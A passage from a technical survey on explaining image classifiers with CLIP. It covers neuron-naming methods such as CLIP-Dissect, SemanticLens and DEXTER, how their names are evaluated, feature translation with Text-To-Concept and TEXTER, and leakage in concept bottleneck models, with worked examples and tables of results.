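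CLIP-Dissect removes one cause of this problem, since the probe images no longer need concept labels and a researcher can use the training data. But the choice of probe images still has a large effect. Oikarinen and Weng named the last-layer neurons of the same ResNet-50 with four sets of probe images. The middle column of the table shows how often the method picked the correct class name out of 1,000. For the last column, the method chose from 20,000 common English words, and the sentence encoder mpnet measured how close the chosen word was to the class name (1 means identical).

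| Probe images | Correct class name | Closeness of the common word |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 46.2% | 0.37 |
| Broden (Network Dissection's dataset) | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% | 0.52 |

The concept set matters at least as much. With ImageNet images, closeness was 0.42 for a list of 3,000 common words, 0.47 for 10,000, 0.53 for 20,000 and 0.97 for the list of class names. The 95% accuracy therefore comes from a test in which the right answer was on the list and training had pushed the neurons to respond to named classes. A hidden neuron may not respond to anything with a name, and a researcher can't know in advance which words its list needs.

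CLIP-Dissect can sometimes find the right name for a neuron even when no probe image shows the concept. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet with its images the method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the little blue heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the classifier and CLIP both treat these pictures as slightly heron-like. However, about 60% of the names were wrong, and looking at the top images would not show a user which ones were right.

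### SemanticLens: averaging the images that activate a neuron

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represent each neuron as a vector in CLIP's embedding space. They collect the images that activate the neuron most and trace its activation back through the target model to score how relevant each pixel was. They then crop each image to remove regions with less than 1% of the highest relevance. CLIP's image encoder turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the neuron's vector. In their ImageNet experiments, 30 crops were enough for a stable average.

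A researcher can then search the neurons by typing in a phrase. SemanticLens returns the neuron whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the phrase's vector, after subtracting the neuron's similarity to an empty text. To name a neuron, it picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the neuron's. If even the best phrase falls below a threshold, the neuron stays unnamed, a sensible safeguard when the concept set lacks the right word. Dreyer and colleagues also use the neuron vectors to compare models and to audit a melanoma classifier.

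The cropping uses more evidence from the target model and should help with small details and off-centre objects, which CLIP tends to overlook. How well it works depends on the tracing method, and Dreyer and colleagues had to use a rougher method with vision transformers.

SemanticLens doesn't use images on which the neuron is inactive. If all the CLIP vectors have length 1, choosing the phrase closest to the average vector is the same as choosing the phrase with the highest average CLIP score on the crops. Without cropping, the two husky photographs above would give 0.295 for "husky" and 0.255 for "snow". Adding the picture that shows only snow would make "snow" win narrowly, by 0.260 to 0.253. Correlation also changed the label from "husky" to "snow", but by a much wider margin, because it depends only on how a phrase's scores vary between images. If CLIP gave "husky" an extra 0.02 on every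 picture, the correlations would stay the same, but SemanticLens would choose "husky" again.

Neither method's names show whether the classifier uses the neuron. In a ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that the larger the weight from a hidden neuron to a class, the more similar the neuron's name tended to be to the class's name. The correlation was 0.12 over all 2 million weights and 0.26 for the 50,000 largest. SemanticLens measures a neuron's use directly, with a relevance score for how much it contributed to a given prediction. The score is computed without CLIP, so it can be reliable even when the neuron's name is not.

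### DEXTER: searching for a prompt that activates the neuron

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures that activate the target neuron, so it needs no probe images. The neuron can be a hidden unit or the output for a class.

The search starts from a sentence with blanks. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills each blank, and CLIP's text encoder turns the completed sentence into the input for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The target model then processes the generated image. The loss is −n for a hidden neuron with activation n, or −log n for a class probability n. Training changes only a set of vectors placed in front of BERT's input, which influence the words it fills in. After the search, a chatbot that accepts images can caption the generated images and write a report on what they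 have in common.

The training signal weakens over the long path from the activation back to these vectors. DEXTER therefore records which word has worked best on average in each blank and also trains BERT's input towards that word. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the class. With several blanks, the average was 75 images per class with the extra training signal and 12 without it.

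Prompts with only the class name averaged 65. Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over them came from 15 classes for which annotators had marked the classifier's features as spurious, such as a background. On these classes, DEXTER scored 63 and the class-name prompts scored 43. On 15 classes with features that belong to the object, the scores were 88 and 86. This difference would be expected if DEXTER finds the surroundings on which the classifier relies. For the class "dog sled", for example, none of the classifier's five strongest features involved a sled. However, results varied so much between classes that 15 per group is a small sample.

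DEXTER's evidence is better than a CLIP score in one important way, because the picture has to activate the target model itself. The weak point is the step from the words to the picture. If the generator puts snow behind every husky, the prompt "husky" activates a snow neuron, and DEXTER may settle on the wrong word. Carnemolla and colleagues tested for some errors of this type. When they started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, it still found features of the right class. They also added the most prominent visual cue from each written report to the image prompt, and the activation rose. This shows that adding the cue affects the classifier, but "husky" would also pass this test, because adding it to the prompt would add snow to the picture.

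### Testing whether the names are right

Hidden neurons have no known correct names to check against, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a name by generating images from it and checking whether the neuron responds. The method uses a version of Stable Diffusion to generate 50 images, then compares the neuron's activations on them with those on ordinary photographs from the target model's validation data. It uses two measures for the comparison. AUC is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. The mean activation difference is the gap between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation on the ordinary photographs.

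The test was first checked on output neurons of four classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had one between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The test was then applied to names for 50 randomly chosen neurons in the second-to-last layer of six models. Of the naming methods, INVERT picks the human-annotated label that best separates a neuron's strong activations from the rest, and MILAN uses a small language model trained to describe a neuron's top images.

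| Target model | Training data | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

CLIP-Dissect does well here without any human labels. INVERT has a small lead on most models, possibly because it chooses names by maximising AUC, which the test also measures. CLIP-Dissect was ahead on mean activation difference for all the convolutional networks. MILAN often produced names such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so its scores may be too low.

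Kopf and colleagues tested a fourth method, FALCON, only on layers of a ResNet-18, where its AUC was about 0.5. FALCON also uses CLIP to match text to a neuron's top images, so using CLIP doesn't guarantee good names. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FALCON, because it is designed for a preselected group of neurons and Kopf and colleagues drew theirs at random.

#### Names that are too narrow or too broad

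CoSy can give a high score to a name that covers only part of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all cats and the method calls it "black cat". Every generated image of a black cat activates the neuron. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary photographs show cats, the AUC is 0.99, the same as for the correct name "cat".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures for this kind of failure, starting with neurons and labels that match well. The missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which imitates a name that is too broad. A useful measure's score should fall in both tests. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which each measure's score fell.

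| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC as CoSy computes it | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| AUC with neuron and concept swapped | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Share of top images that show the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |

Both of CoSy's measures fail the missing-labels test but pass the other. They would give the name "animal" a low score for a cat neuron, since the generator would draw dogs and horses too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a test with generated images more or less needs measures of this kind. The ordinary photographs may contain unlabelled cats, and a stricter measure would mark down the correct name because of them. The researchers suggest using generated images only to check whether the concept activates the neuron, and labelled photographs to check whether the images that activate it show the concept.

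The fourth row of the table is the usual human test, in which people see a neuron's top images and judge whether the name fits. Oikarinen and Weng used it to evaluate CLIP-Dissect. The test can't detect a name that is too broad, because "animal" fits every top image of a neuron that responds only to cats.

#### What human raters found

Correlation passes both tests, but it needs a judgement on every probe image, not just the top ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that this would cost about $600 per name with three raters. They reduced the cost to 72 cents. Their main saving came from showing raters mostly images where the neuron was active and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, gave the name a high score, then reweighting the answers to correct for the selection. They also combined the answers, which were wrong about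 13% of the time, with a prior probability that the concept was present, either set to 1% for every image or estimated by SigLIP.

Raters judged the names that five methods gave to 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models to write names. Linear Explanations, restricted here to one concept per neuron, picks the concept whose SigLIP scores best predict the neuron's whole range of activations. The table shows the average correlation between the neurons' activations and the raters' labels.

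| Method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, flat prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

CLIP-Dissect came second on average, ahead of newer methods based on language models, which use much more compute. But all the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 3% of the variance in a neuron's activations. In the same layer of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's names had an AUC of 0.95 in CoSy. Rater errors explain some of the difference, but the two results are compatible, because a picture of the named concept may reliably activate the neuron even though most of its activity comes from other things. The name "husky"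 is therefore best read as one thing that activates the neuron, rather than a full description.

### Do the tests share CLIP's blind spots?

Nearly all of these tests use CLIP or a related model, but at different stages. Whether this hides errors depends on the stage. None of the studies measured this effect directly, so it has to be inferred from how each test works.

Scoring names with SigLIP is the evaluation most vulnerable to errors shared with CLIP. If SigLIP can't distinguish huskies from malamutes either, it gives both names the same score and the wrong name goes unnoticed. Oikarinen and colleagues used such a score to decide which methods to include in their study with human raters. SigLIP scores and human ratings put the five methods in nearly the same order, which is good evidence that the scores are reliable for common ImageNet concepts. It is weak evidence for concepts on which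 CLIP and similar models fail, because these have little effect on an average over randomly chosen neurons.

CoSy is better protected against CLIP's errors, because it scores a name by how strongly the target model's neuron responds to images generated from that name. If CLIP-Dissect names a night-snake neuron "rattlesnake", the generator produces rattlesnakes, the neuron doesn't activate, and the name scores poorly, as it should. But the correct name may also score poorly. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and if it was trained on few images of night snakes, it may generate some other snake. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that generators may be unable to depict some concepts. They also chose their generator and prompt by measuring how similar generated images were to real ones in CLIP's embedding space, so visual details that CLIP ignores didn't affect the choice.

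CoSy is more likely to give a wrong name a high score when the generator and CLIP share the same associations. If both were trained on web images in which huskies usually stand in snow, CLIP-Dissect may name a snow neuron "husky", and the generator will then draw huskies in snow, which activate the neuron. DEXTER could make the same mistake. Generating some images of huskies on grass and others of snow without dogs would show which of the two activates the neuron.

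The choice of text encoder can also affect comparisons between neuron names and known class names. Oikarinen and Weng measured closeness with both CLIP's text encoder and mpnet, which is unrelated to CLIP. CLIP-Dissect scored higher than MILAN and Network Dissection with both encoders, so its lead doesn't depend on using CLIP to measure closeness. MILAN scored higher than Network Dissection with CLIP's encoder but lower with mpnet.

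Human raters can see differences that CLIP misses, such as which way a dog is facing. But in the crowdsourced study, SigLIP influenced which 90 of the 50,000 images they saw for each name. The reweighting makes the estimate fair on average over many repetitions, but a single sample will often lack images that SigLIP wrongly scored low. The SigLIP prior also raised the ViT-B/16 score of Linear Explanations, which uses SigLIP to choose its names, from 0.15 to 0.24, the largest gain of any method. Linear Explanations also ranked first with the flat prior, but by a smaller margin.

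Raters also have gaps in their knowledge. These raters were paid online workers who were told to look up unfamiliar words, such as "ground beetle", with an image search. An image search can help them tell a husky from a malamute, though slowly. For a neuron that responds to one type of skin lesion, the test would need dermatologists.

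## Translating a model's features into CLIP's space

CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens name a model's neurons one at a time. Text-To-Concept, a method by Moayeri and colleagues, translates the model's whole feature vector into CLIP's embedding space. Its explanations can use only the features that the translation preserves.

### Fitting the aligner

The aligner is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, from the target model's features z = f(x) to E(x), CLIP's vector for the same image:

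h(z) = Wz + b

Moayeri and colleagues pass ImageNet's training images through both encoders and choose the W and b that minimise the average of ‖Wf(x) + b − E(x)‖². Fitting them requires no class labels or texts. To compare an image with a phrase such as "red food", they compute the cosine similarity between h(z) and the phrase's text vector, averaged over several templates. Each target model needs only one aligner, which works for every phrase.

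Restricting the aligner to affine maps limits what it can add to the target model's features. A deep network used as the aligner could compute new concepts from those features, and the explanations might then describe the aligner instead of the model.

Moayeri and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variance in one model's vectors that the aligner predicts from the other model's features. R² was above 0.6 for many of the model pairs they tried. Mapping CLIP's text vectors into the target model's space worked less well, possibly because CLIP's embedding has fewer dimensions.

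### What the translated features can recognise

The main test was zero-shot classification with h(z) in place of CLIP's image vector. The target models had about 25 million parameters, compared with 80 million for the CLIP model. Their training set, ImageNet, is about 0.3% the size of CLIP's.

Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy at sorting ImageNet photographs into 17 broad categories, compared with 6% for guessing. In a few tests, translated features beat CLIP's own image vectors, even though CLIP's text encoder supplied the class vectors.

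Most of the models also beat CLIP at recognising colours, but the test used only eleven plain patches, one per colour, so a single mistake lowers the score by nine points. Colour recognition was weaker on real photographs. On RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs with 28 annotated attributes, the cosine between translated features and an attribute's text had an average AUROC of 0.8. Attributes that name parts of objects scored highest and colours scored lowest.

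Most models did only slightly better than chance at recognizing digits, and CLIP also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that models trained on ImageNet may not encode what distinguishes one digit from another. The aligner could also be the cause, since training it on photographs of animals and objects does little to make it preserve the shapes of digits. Training a linear classifier on the original features with labelled digits would show which explanation is right.

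Moayeri and colleagues' results support the claim that a linear map can recover much of what CLIP encodes about ordinary photographs from the features of other models. They infer the broader claim that diverse models "represent input samples relatively similarly", but the other models' features may also contain a lot that CLIP doesn't encode. When the researchers fitted aligners in the other direction, from CLIP to other models, the translated vectors kept less of those models' accuracy. They attribute this to CLIP having fewer dimensions. Whatever the reason, the other models use information that a linear map can't recover from CLIP's vector.

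They also compared principal components, the directions along which a model's features vary most. For many pairs of models, the leading components corresponded almost one to one, though not among vision transformers trained with labels. The first few components matched best. But a classification head can put a large weight on a direction along which the features hardly vary, so two models with matching leading components may still use different evidence.

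### A feature that no text can reveal

The least-squares solution shows which features the aligner keeps. Subtract the averages from the features and from CLIP's vectors, so that b drops out. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives W Cov(z) = Cov(E, z), and therefore

W = Cov(E, z) Cov(z)⁻¹

Cov(E, z) contains the covariance of each CLIP coordinate with each feature, and Cov(z)⁻¹ corrects for correlation between the features. The classification head does not appear in the formula, so a feature gets no extra weight for being important to the prediction.

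Suppose a classifier of ladybirds has two features. A measures how red the wing cases are and B measures the number of spots. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. The logit for "seven-spot ladybird" is A + 3B. CLIP's embedding has two coordinates, whose covariances with A are 0.8 and 0.3. CLIP doesn't register the number of spots, so both covariances with B are 0. Since Cov(z) is the identity matrix, W equals Cov(E, z):

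| | Column for A | Column for B |
|---|---|---|
| First CLIP coordinate | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second CLIP coordinate | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose two photographs both have A = 1, but B is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Their logits are 4 and −2, but both have the translated features (0.8, 0.3), so every phrase, including "seven spots", gets the same score on both.

Fitting on more images of the same kind only brings the estimate of B's column closer to zero. The column can be zero even when A and B are correlated, because it is zero whenever B adds nothing to a linear prediction of CLIP's vector from the other features. In a real model the column will rarely be exactly zero, but it can be so small that text scores barely change with a feature that strongly affects the logit.

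R² doesn't detect this problem, because it measures how well the features predict CLIP's vectors. If CLIP's coordinates were exact multiples of A, R² would be 1 and B would still be missing from the translated features. A better check is to predict the class logit from the translated features. In the example, the logit's variance is 1 + 9 = 10, and the translated features can explain only the 1 that comes from A. From a result of 10%, the researcher would learn that most of the evidence is missing, but not what it is.

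### A feature that gets another concept's name

The aligner can also name a feature after something that only correlates with it. Suppose a classifier has learnt to predict "horse" from a faint noise pattern left by one photographer's camera. Its only feature, M, is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. CLIP doesn't encode the pattern but has a coordinate that is 1 for images with horses and 0 for the rest. Half of the images used to fit the aligner show horses, and the pattern appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the others.

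The covariance between M and the horse coordinate is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the variance of M is 0.25. The slope is therefore 0.8, so the aligner predicts a horse coordinate of 0.1 + 0.8M. A photo of an empty field taken with that camera gets 0.9, and a photo of a horse taken with another camera gets 0.1. The explanation for the empty field would be "horse", although the model can't detect horses.

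Zero-shot accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the translated feature would still distinguish horses from other subjects with 90% accuracy on new photographs with the same mixture of cameras. High zero-shot accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model has learnt a concept, especially when the test photographs resemble those used to fit the aligner.

If the classifier also had a feature that tracked horses perfectly, that feature would get a slope of 1 and M would get 0. The camera pattern would then be missing from the explanation instead of being labeled "horse", and no phrase could reveal it in either case.

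### Bringing in the classes and the classification head

Moayeri and colleagues also tried training the aligner to classify labelled ImageNet images by their cosine similarity to the text vectors of the class names. Compared with least squares, this raised zero-shot accuracy by about 5 points on tasks related to ImageNet but lowered it by about 11 points on unrelated ones, such as textures and shapes. This training gives weight to any feature that helps separate the classes, so the column for the number of spots would no longer be zero. But the aligner would map that feature towards the text "seven-spot ladybird", and nothing in the training would connect it with "seven spots".

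They also propose an aligner, W, that needs no images. It would solve TW = G, where T contains CLIP's text vectors for the class names and G is the matrix of the head's class weights. It would then reproduce the classifier's logits, apart from the constant terms. Often no exact solution will exist, because the rank of TW can't exceed the dimension of CLIP's embedding. Even an exact solution would guarantee a meaning in the target model only for the class names, not for other phrases such as "seven spots".

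Moayeri and colleagues also use the original aligner to translate the head's weights directly. They pass the weight vector w_c of a class through the aligner and use the language model GPT-2 to turn the result into one word. Online workers judged that 92–95% of the words were relevant to pictures of the class and that 60–71% described the main object. For one model, the water tower class yielded "freeway", which may mean that the model relies on a shortcut.

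This procedure has the same limitation. In the ladybird example, the weights are (1, 3), but Ww_c is (0.8, 0.3), so the weight of 3 contributes nothing. The result also depends on arbitrary units. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, but refitting the aligner also halves the feature's column, so its contribution to Ww_c falls to a quarter. W Cov(z) w_c would avoid this because it equals the covariance between CLIP's vector and the class logit.

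### Translating each component separately

A single aligner describes the final features but not which part of the network produced them. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, split the features of a vision transformer into contributions from its components. These are attention heads, which combine information from different patches, and small networks called MLPs, which process each patch separately. Components add their outputs to a running total, so the final features are a sum, z = Σ cᵢ. Each component gets its own linear map fᵢ, and training minimises

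average of [1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), E)] + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

where I is the identity matrix. The first term matches the sum of the translated contributions to CLIP's vector. The second term favours maps that preserve lengths and angles, so that a feature that dominates a component before translation also dominates it afterwards.

This penalty discourages the aligner from giving the number of spots a zero column. But if CLIP's vector is unrelated to the number of spots, matching it doesn't determine where that feature should go in CLIP's space. The feature may end up near any phrase, so the penalty can give it an arbitrary name when it would otherwise have had none.

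Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the names using the target model's own classification head. For each component of DeiT, a transformer, they listed the ten ImageNet classes whose weight vectors captured the most variation in its output. They then made a second list using the translated component and CLIP's text vectors for the class names. With a single map for all components, 8% of the names matched. Using separate maps raised this to 15.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 18.5%. Random lists would match about 1% of the time, so the translation preserves some information, but even the best result leaves more than four in five names different. Some of these are near misses, such as "bookstore" for "library".

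Broader labels seem more useful. The researchers selected ten components that responded to "location" but not to "bird" and replaced their outputs with averages. They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. DeiT's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 73.3% to 81.5%, and DINO's from 80.0% to 91.1%. This is evidence about the target models because CLIP only chose the components. However, explanations usually require a much more specific label than "location". The method also counts only a component's direct contribution to the final features and misses its effects through later components.

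### Mapping text into the classifier's space

The spot count disappears in the ladybird example because CLIP's image vectors determine the aligner. *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) avoids this by using the classifier's own weights. It encodes "an image of a tench" with MPNet, a text encoder trained without images, and trains a small network to turn that encoding into the classifier's weight vector for tench, a kind of fish. The method does the same for the other class names. The network can then map any text into the classifier's feature space, where the method computes the cosine similarity between the mapped text and an image's features.

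In the ladybird example, the training target for the class name would be the direction of (1, 3), so the spots would count for more than the colour. The phrase "seven spots" is much less certain to map to B, because the network has to learn how to map all other text from only 1,000 class names. Sammani and Deligiannis acknowledge that this problem has no single correct solution.

To measure how well the map generalises, they trained it on 900 classes and classified images of the other 100, with all 1,000 class names as options. Top-1 accuracy was 33.3% for a ResNet-50, 10.8% for BEiT-L/16 and 2.2% for ViT-L/16. Descriptive words may be even harder for the map than unseen classes. On a dataset of textures, the ResNet-50 reached 14.4%, compared with 41.7% for CLIP.

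With accuracy this low, strange explanations are hard to interpret. BEiT-L/16's top phrase for an image of a tench was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the transformer processes the fins in separate patches and misidentifies them as legs. A simpler possibility is that the map put "10 legs" in the wrong place.

To generate full sentences, the method uses GPT-2 to propose words and favours those whose mapped text is closest to the image's features. When a classifier mistook a turtle for a volcano, the method attributed the mistake to "a bright red glow". But the image's features also reflect content that may not matter to the prediction. The explanation for a pill bottle mentioned caffeine and garlic powder, apparently because of jars in the background.

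After generating several sentences, the method uses CLIP again and keeps the sentence with the highest CLIP score for the image. Sammani and Deligiannis chose this score as an independent check, since the cosine with the classifier's features had already guided the writing. The method can therefore discard a sentence about a feature CLIP doesn't recognise, even if the map has translated that feature correctly.

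### Grafting a network into CLIP

In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) insert parts of the target model into CLIP. They run the same images through the target model (a ResNet-50) and a CLIP image encoder with a similar architecture, then compare their activation maps, which record a channel's output at each position in the image. Where a map from the target model correlates strongly with one of CLIP's, they adjust its size and scale and use it to replace CLIP's map. They then check how CLIP's scores for a set of captions change.

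Their target model distinguished handwritten fives from eights, but in its training data every five was red and every eight green. After the graft, captions about colour dominated those about shape, which correctly revealed the shortcut. When they retrained the model on greyscale images and repeated the graft, captions about shape dominated.

This test had only two candidate explanations, and the researchers knew the answer in advance. The method seems unlikely to find an unexpected feature, because its matching step selects maps that resemble CLIP's and would probably leave out a map unrelated to anything in CLIP. CLIP has 3,840 replaceable maps and the target model has 22,720, so at most 16.9% of the target's maps can enter the graft. The selection also doesn't account for how much the target model's head uses each map. If a map matched CLIP's perfectly, swapping it in would change nothing,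 so the change in scores partly measures how imperfect the matches are.

### TEXTER: translating a picture of the decisive neurons

Text-To-Concept describes everything prominent in a model's features, whether or not the classification head uses it. For a photograph in which a classifier had detected a person, Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". For the same photograph, TEXTER, which Yamauchi and colleagues introduced in 2025, returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

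TEXTER works in four steps.

1. It scores each neuron's contribution to the predicted class with integrated gradients, which average the gradient of the logit on the way from a zero vector to the actual features and multiply it by the neuron's activation. For a linear head, the score is simply activation times weight.
2. It selects the six highest-scoring neurons and optimises a synthetic image to activate them as strongly as possible. The optimisation holds the strength of each spatial frequency fixed to keep the result closer to a natural image.
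3. It runs crops of the synthetic image through the target model and the aligner.
4. It returns the phrases closest to the translated features, from a list of about 130. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and a chatbot that sees the photograph writes the other 30.

On the ladybird with A = 1 and B = 1, A contributes 1 and B contributes 3, so TEXTER would correctly select B, the spot-counting neuron, and produce an image that activates it. But the features of that image then pass through the same kind of aligner, where B's column is zero, so TEXTER can still lose the decisive feature even though it takes account of the classification head.

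Individual neurons in transformers tend to mix several concepts, so for these models Yamauchi and colleagues added a sparse autoencoder and selected its units instead of the original neurons. To check the synthetic images, they generated one for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested whether the classifier assigned both images to the same class. They also measured the cosine between the classifier's logits for the two images.

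| Target model | Same class, no autoencoder | Same class, with autoencoder | Logit cosine, no autoencoder | Logit cosine, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The autoencoder makes the method usable on transformers, raising agreement for ViT from 0.11 to 0.99, but it makes the images worse for convolutional networks. ViT's logit cosine is still only 0.44, so its outputs for the other classes differ considerably between the photograph and the synthetic image.

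Agreement on the class also doesn't show that the classifier relies on the same features for both predictions. TEXTER chooses neurons that raise the class logit and then maximises their activation, so the synthetic image should usually get the right class. Exaggerated orange scales could be enough for that, even if the aquarium glass contributed much of the goldfish logit for the photograph. The check doesn't test the phrases either, so a wrong phrase would leave every number in the table unchanged. The aligner was trained on photographs and may translate the features of synthetic images badly.

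For one photograph of a goldfish, TEXTER returned phrases such as "bright orange coloration" for two ResNets and "glass aquarium" for DINO ViT-S/8. A plain CLIP score could not produce this difference. To confirm the difference, a researcher would have to remove the aquarium from the photograph and see whether only the DINO model's goldfish logit fell.

Yamauchi and colleagues mostly grade the phrases by their similarity to TEXTER's own synthetic images, which favours TEXTER. When they used the original ImageNet photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored highest on all five models. For ResNet-50, the average CLIP scores were 0.317 for Text-To-Concept, 0.311 for TEXTER and 0.308 for phrases drawn at random from the list. The random phrases score well because nearly all the candidates describe the predicted class. A phrase like "whisker spots" for a cat can therefore sound convincing even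 if it is a poor choice.

A further test used CLIPSeg, a model that marks the part of an image that a phrase describes. The researchers gradually revealed the marked regions on a blank image and measured the average class score as they did so. For ResNet-18, the score was 0.508 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.476 with Text-To-Concept's and 0.469 with random ones. TEXTER also scored highest on the other four models. This is better evidence, because the result depends on the target model's output. But "cat body" and "striped pattern" mark nearly the same pixels, so the test can't determine which of them matters. In later work, Yamauchi and colleagues found that a small step towards TEXTER's top phrase still lowered ResNet-18's class logit in 31% of cases, compared with 44% for Text-To-Concept.

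## Concept bottlenecks trained on CLIP's labels

Neuron naming and feature translation leave the target model unchanged and look for words that describe it. A concept bottleneck model keeps the vision encoder but replaces the classification head with two new layers, one that scores concepts and one that predicts the class. In many recent versions, whether each score tracks the concept it is named after depends on CLIP.

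### Building the bottleneck

Researchers build the label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues in five steps.

1. They take a trained vision encoder f, called the backbone, and freeze it, so that its features z = f(x) no longer change.
2. They ask a language model for the visual features of each class and merge the answers into a concept set of K phrases.
3. CLIP scores every training image against every phrase. These scores are the surrogate labels.
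4. They train a projection, usually a single matrix W, so that the K numbers in Wz reproduce the surrogate labels.
5. They freeze the projection and train a linear final layer to predict the class from the K concept scores. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to exactly zero, so that each class depends on fewer concepts.

In step 4, training compares the projection's list of outputs for each concept with CLIP's list of scores on the same training images. It standardises both lists to mean 0 and variance 1, cubes every entry, and maximises the cosine between them. Cubing gives more weight to images with extreme scores, since an entry of 3 becomes 27 while an entry of 1 stays at 1.

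Once trained, the model runs without CLIP. To explain a prediction, it multiplies each concept's score by its weight for the predicted class and lists the largest products. If "orange scales" has a score of 2 and a weight of 0.8, it contributes 1.6 to the goldfish logit.

A post-hoc bottleneck is one added to a trained, frozen backbone, as the label-free bottleneck is. Others learn the projection from a separate dataset, such as Broden, that has human concept labels. If the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, the text vectors of the phrases can serve as the rows of W without training.

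In every version, the explanation applies to the new classifier, not the one the researcher started with. For example, the original head may have predicted "goldfish" from aquarium glass. If the concept set contains only parts of fish, the new final layer has to predict "goldfish" from those parts, so its list of concepts doesn't show what the original head used.

### Leakage: accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

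A concept score is a number with many digits, so it can carry information about the image that is unrelated to the concept's name. When the final layer uses this information, researchers call it leakage. Papers on concept bottlenecks usually report classification accuracy, on the assumption that a model is unlikely to predict the right class from meaningless concept scores, but leakage can also make predictions accurate.

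The ladybird classifier from the previous section shows how far this can go. Its features were A, the redness of the wing cases, and B, the number of spots, and its logit for "seven-spot ladybird" was A + 3B. Suppose a bottleneck has two concepts, "shiny" and "leafy", and that arbitrary weights give them the scores A + B and A − B. Neither score measures what its name suggests. A final layer with weights 2 and −1 nevertheless computes

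2(A + B) − (A − B) = A + 3B

which is exactly the original logit. The explanation would be that the insect is shiny and not leafy.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a general version. Suppose the features have d dimensions but always lie in a subspace of only m dimensions. Then z = By, where the d × m matrix B spans the subspace and y is a list of m numbers. A random K × d matrix R turns the features into K meaningless concept scores:

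v = Rz = RBy

If K is at least m, the matrix RB has full column rank with probability 1, so two different values of y never give the same scores. Its pseudoinverse, (RB)⁺, then recovers y from v. With G for the weights of the original head, the original logits (apart from constant terms) are

Gz = GB(RB)⁺v

The product GB(RB)⁺ is a fixed matrix, so a linear final layer can learn it and reproduce every prediction of the original model.

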